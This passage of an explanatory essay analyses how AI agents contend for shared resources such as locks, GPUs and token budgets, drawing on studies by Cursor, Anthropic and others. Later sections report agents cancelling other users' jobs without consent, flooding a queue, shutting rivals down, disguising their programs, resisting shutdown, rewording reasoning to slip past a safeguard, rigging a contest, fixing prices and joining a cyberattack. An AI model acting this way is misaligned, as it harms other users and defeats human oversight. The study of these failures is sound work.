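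No model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, even when losing badly. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. When both sides had a record of doing what they announced, conflict came sooner, although credible threats are supposed to deter it.

A time limit changed which models won. Of the 21 games, 12 had a deadline and nine did not.

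| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |

Each percentage comes from only a few games, so the exact values mean little, but the reversal is large. One model that had seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when the deadline would otherwise have brought defeat. A deadline can also make agents in a waiting contest stop yielding, because little waiting remains before a possible tie. In Payne's games, by contrast, the deadline set when the side that was behind would lose.

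These crises are not wars of attrition, because Payne's leaders decided how hard to fight as well as whether to stay, and there was a small random chance that an action would be more severe than the one they chose. A leader could also reduce its losses without giving up its claim by choosing less violent actions. An agent waiting for a GPU can do this only if its software lets it lose less while it waits.

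Even so, two models that took part in both studies behaved very differently in Payne's crises than in the Chicken stories. GPT-5.2 yielded on both sides in 97% of the stories and Gemini 3 Flash in 95%, yet neither withdrew from any of the crises. In the stories, the models made a single decision with a disaster clearly in view, whereas in the crises they had a rival to defeat over many turns, and some scenarios included a warning that a leader who backed down would lose allies. How readily these models yielded therefore depended heavily on the situation described to them, and neither result can safely be used to predict how long the same model would wait for a locked file.

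## Locks, shared compute and sabotage among working agents

An agent that has locked a file determines how long every other agent waits to use it. In a war of attrition, waiting hurts both contenders until one yields, but with a lock it hurts only the agents in the queue, and the holder may not notice them. They may never get a turn simply because the holder forgets to release the lock, not because it has a strategic reason to keep it.

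### Locks that agents forget to release

In 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, published two accounts of running large groups of agents on one software project, such as a web browser written from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first design, in which all the agents had equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

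Agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when locking worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's fuller account, puts the figure at one to three. More prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

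A single lock can limit the output of a whole group. If an agent working alone would hold the lock for a fraction s of its time, a group of any size can do at most 1/s times the work of one agent, because only one agent can hold the lock at once. Cursor's twenty agents produced the output of two or three. If the lock was their only bottleneck, each agent held it for between a third and a half of its working time, and about seventeen of the twenty added no output and only lengthened the queue.

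These agents all worked for the same employer on the same project, so none had a reason to outlast the others. Their problem was more like that of Myatt's players, who sometimes try to leave and fail. The rule that the holder keeps the resource until it has finished works only if the holder does finish and release it. Engineers often guard against a stuck holder with a lock that expires unless the holder renews it, but Lin doesn't mention trying one.

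Cursor first replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed at once if another agent had changed the file since the writer last read it. No agent could now block the rest by forgetting to release a lock. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents were still confused and still avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. Avoiding a contested task is a way of yielding immediately, which saves the agent time but leaves the hard work undone.

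The lasting change was a hierarchy. Planners divide the project into tasks and can hand part of their area to subplanners. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and sends back a written report when it finishes. Two earlier versions had failed for other reasons. In one, everything waited for the slowest worker. In the other, a single lead agent had so many duties that it sometimes slept at random or declared the job complete too early. The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour during a week-long run.

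Workers in this system still sometimes edit the same file, and Cursor lets them. When it required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could hold up the whole group, and many agents got in each other's way trying to fix it. Letting agents redo some work slowed the group less than making them wait. Lin's evidence is an engineer's experience of successive designs, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, not a controlled comparison.

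### When the loser has something else to do

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project that used locks with much less trouble. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux operating system.

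An agent locked a task by putting a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that synchronized their copies of the project forced the second to pick a different one. Instead of waiting, that agent took the next task from a long list, so V was close to zero and the agents had little to contend for.

That changed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established one. The agents then hit different bugs in different files, so they could work on separate things again without any change to how they dealt with each other.

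### Agents that cannot tell time

Carlini also writes that Claude has "time blindness": it can't tell time and, if left alone, will spend hours running tests instead of making progress. To work around this, he gave the test program a fast mode, on by default, that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

An agent that doesn't keep track of time would have no reason to yield in a waiting contest, because it sees no loss in waiting another minute and its rival might be about to leave. If neither agent keeps track of time, neither leaves. If only one doesn't, it can have an advantage, because a rival that knows what it is facing does best to leave at once.

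Users also lose money when their agents count only part of the cost of waiting. Suppose the GPU is worth $60 to each user and each minute of standoff costs each user $1. If the agents in the random equilibrium count only part of that dollar, they yield too slowly, and their users pay for the extra minutes.

| Share of the cost that each agent counts | Average length of the contest | Average cost to each user | Average net result for each user |
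|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 30 minutes | $30 | $0 |
| Half | 1 hour | $60 | −$30 |
| A tenth | 5 hours | $300 | −$270 |
| None | No end | No limit | No limit to the loss |

In the earlier examples, cheaper waiting left the total loss unchanged, but here the users still pay the full price for every minute.

Carlini's remark is a reason to expect this failure rather than an observation of it, because it comes from one project in which no agent was trying to outlast another. In negotiation experiments by Sehgal and colleagues, a visible countdown made agreement much more likely, which suggests that a clock in the agent's input would help.

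### Separate agents on one compute budget

Cursor's and Carlini's agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested agents that each worked for a different user. In 77 scenarios across four simulated environments, it compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent serving every user. The table shows results for teams whose members could message each other. Each figure is a share of the best possible result, except for the clinic, where it is the share of patients handled successfully.

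| What the agents shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token budget for overnight jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Test machines before a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full appointment book | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged group orders and bookings. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

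The gap was widest over the token budget. Four to sixteen researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and the shared budget couldn't cover them all. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was only 100 million. One had forty tests for an executive's launch decision, another had ten runs for a research paper, and a third had forty routine checks. The fourth had a large two-stage build and said Friday would be fine.

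All the jobs started automatically within 25 minutes, so an agent that did nothing kept its claim on the budget. At the planned rates, the jobs together used about 320,000 tokens a minute. If no agent gave way, the budget would run out after a little over five hours. Most of the jobs needed fifteen hours, and even the first stage of the build needed more than five, so nothing would have finished and the users would have lost the whole value of the budget, even if no agent had chosen to compete for it.

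Yielding late also wasted tokens, because cancelling a job did not return the tokens it had already used. The budget could have covered, for example, all forty launch tests and five of the ten research runs. Under that plan, each hour the agents waited before dropping the other jobs would have wasted 12.6 million tokens, enough for seven launch tests.

Teams that couldn't exchange messages came close to this total loss, reaching 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but many agents never acted at all, especially in large teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In nearly all the sixteen-agent runs with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, no agent tried to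 act in the last third of the night.

Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams scored lower, and that their lower scores were associated with fewer active agents, later first actions and, above all, more tokens used on jobs that never finished. They suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. But the large and small teams faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole decline.

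### What a leader and a list of priorities changed

The researchers then added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the Claude teams. In some tests only the leader could change jobs, and in others it gave advice. Both arrangements beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the leader also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

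The setup of this comparison favours the leader. Every leader was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone." So part of the gain may have come from the instructions rather than from having someone in charge.

The software release allowed a better test of the two. Four agents each had a correction to finish and merge into a project before a deadline, and there was too little machine time to test all four corrections. In the hardest scenario, the agents needed 130 minutes on a single machine and had 105. The best plan was to merge three corrections and drop the fourth. The table shows how much of that plan's value each arrangement achieved.

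| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team with messages | 65% | 55% |
| Team and a leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the release manager's order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the last agent in the order must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Team and a leader, all of whom know the order | 45% | 67% |
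| The same, and the leader drops the last correction at once | 95% | 96% |

A leader with no guidance made both teams perform worse. Knowing the order was enough for Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 also needed a rule telling the last agent to give up. That rule has the form of an equilibrium without waiting. Several of these figures come from only four or five runs, so the differences among the better arrangements may be due to chance.

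In the clinic, the agents yielded too easily. The clinic was fully booked, so an urgent patient could get a place only if an agent moved a routine patient to a new time. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient on a later day instead, as if whoever already had a slot should keep it. Much of the time they had the information they needed but didn't act on it. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 when the agents had firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on news from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, both teams did better than their coordinators, which hadn't received them.

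The agents that arranged group orders failed by ordering too soon. Another agent had nearly always sent them the user's special request, but in a third to a half of cases they placed the order before the message arrived. The researchers reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference.

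### Why an agent might remove its rival

Sometimes an agent can't gain by waiting or rely on a leader, but it can stop its rival. When equal agents each wait a random time for the other to yield, each has an expected payoff of zero. For an agent that considers only its own payoff, any action with a positive expected value is therefore better than waiting.

Suppose A can try to disable B, and the attempt works with probability p. The effort and risk are equivalent to a loss of k for A. A gets the resource, worth V, if the attempt works and returns to a contest worth zero if it fails. The attempt is therefore worth pV − k, and A prefers it to waiting whenever pV is greater than k. If the resource is a GPU worth $60 and k is $1, A prefers the attempt whenever its chance of success is above one in sixty.

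A rule about who goes first doesn't remove this temptation, because the agent that has to yield also gets zero and so has the same reason to try. The rule needs to be backed by something that makes the attempt fail, such as limited permissions, or that leaves the agent worse off for trying, such as a log that leads to a penalty.

If both agents can attack, both may end up worse off. Suppose they decide at the same moment, each attack costs $1 and succeeds half the time, and a disabled agent also loses $40 of other work. If both attacks succeed, nobody gets the GPU. The table lists A's average payoff first and B's second.

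| | B attacks | B only waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | −$6, −$6 | $29, −$20 |
| **A only waits** | −$20, $29 | $0, $0 |

A and B each earn more by attacking, regardless of what the other does, so the contest has become a prisoner's dilemma. Two selfish agents lose $6 each when they could have lost nothing.

All of this assumes that an agent counts only its own payoff. A's calculation includes the harm to B's user only if someone has made it part of k or A's training gives it weight. The formula doesn't apply to an agent that simply won't interfere with others' work.

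Runs with the shared token budget give some evidence of how models differ in interfering with others' jobs. The rules let any agent stop any job, so interfering was easy and certain to work. Agents running OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. An AI model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

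Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it, so these acts don't show that the agents were selfish. Somebody had to drop jobs for anything to finish, and an agent that cancelled another user's routine checks may have been following a sensible plan that it had no authority to impose. Opus 5's restraint gave its users more even results than users of Sonnet 5 or the OpenAI models got.

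Agents can also crowd out rivals without touching their work. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place as often as thirty times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

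### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In all these cases the agents could have taken turns or accepted smaller shares. Other conflicts can't be resolved this way because the agents' goals are incompatible. If two users want the same program rewritten in different languages, taking turns doesn't help, because the agent that finishes second undoes the first agent's work.

Anthropic tested this situation after seeing something similar in real use. It gave three copies of the same Claude model separate machines and told each to convert a program on a fourth machine to a different target language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

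Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents cut off each other's access, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. Some runs never settled. Anthropic classifies the rest as ending by force when an agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one refused to continue, and by truce when all of them agreed to a resolution.

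Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. The software vendor blog hyrax.dev reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force, but these figures do not appear in Anthropic's text. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens with the two older models were still unresolved at the end.

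The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so a high truce rate doesn't mean that an agent was peaceful throughout. Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to resolve conflicts doesn't simply grow with its other abilities, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

In the better outcomes, agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked a person to decide, which was probably the most useful thing they could do given the conflict. Some groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents kept to the agreement and gave up their own users' instructions. The contest ended the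 fighting, but the agents would have dropped two of the three users' requests without asking them.

The experiment shows what agents do once they have incompatible goals and enough access to interfere. It can't show how often agents get into this position, because the researchers put them there. It also didn't test waiting, since each agent could gain by acting at any time and faced no penalty for letting the conflict go on.

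In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an outside commentary from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects that more aggressive training could let subtler mistakes set off such conflicts, even among agents meant to cooperate. Training agents to give way more readily carries a different risk, because agents that easily stop fighting each other may also easily combine against somebody else. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under others helped to make them defer to one another, and a group of its agents joined in a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. In a milder case from Anthropic's own experiments, competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

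### Conflicts that nobody planned

A similar conflict arose by accident while Anthropic was using Mythos 5 internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing before release, describes agents that were supposed to solve mathematics problems separately. A software fault sometimes started several of them in the same working folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the others in their folder and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for instance by disguising their own programs or launching decoys.

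The agents' goals were compatible, since one agent's solution didn't prevent another's. This makes the case closer to a contest over a scarce resource than to the experiment with three languages. But some agents didn't realize they had rivals. They wrongly thought that an automatic safeguard was reacting to words in their reasoning, and they changed their vocabulary to get around it. An agent can't negotiate a truce with a rival it doesn't know about. This may partly explain why the same model fought here but nearly always made peace in the experiment, where the agents worked out what the others wanted.

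Anthropic found only this one instance while monitoring most of its internal use of the model, and it calls such fights very rare. It reports that other kinds of misbehaviour, which it saw more often, appeared in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. That rate is calculated over all monitored responses, including those from agents that weren't competing with another agent. Neither the rate nor a single accident is enough to estimate how often agents fight when they share a folder and a request limit.

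Evidence from outside the laboratories is weaker still. In June 2026 one person reported that an agent running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had cancelled two others' GPU runs. If this one account is accurate, it is the closest real case to the contest between A and B over a single GPU. An agent might cancel a run to take the GPU, or because it mistakes the run for a leftover of its own. Clearly labelling each run with its owner's name would prevent only the mistaken cancellations.
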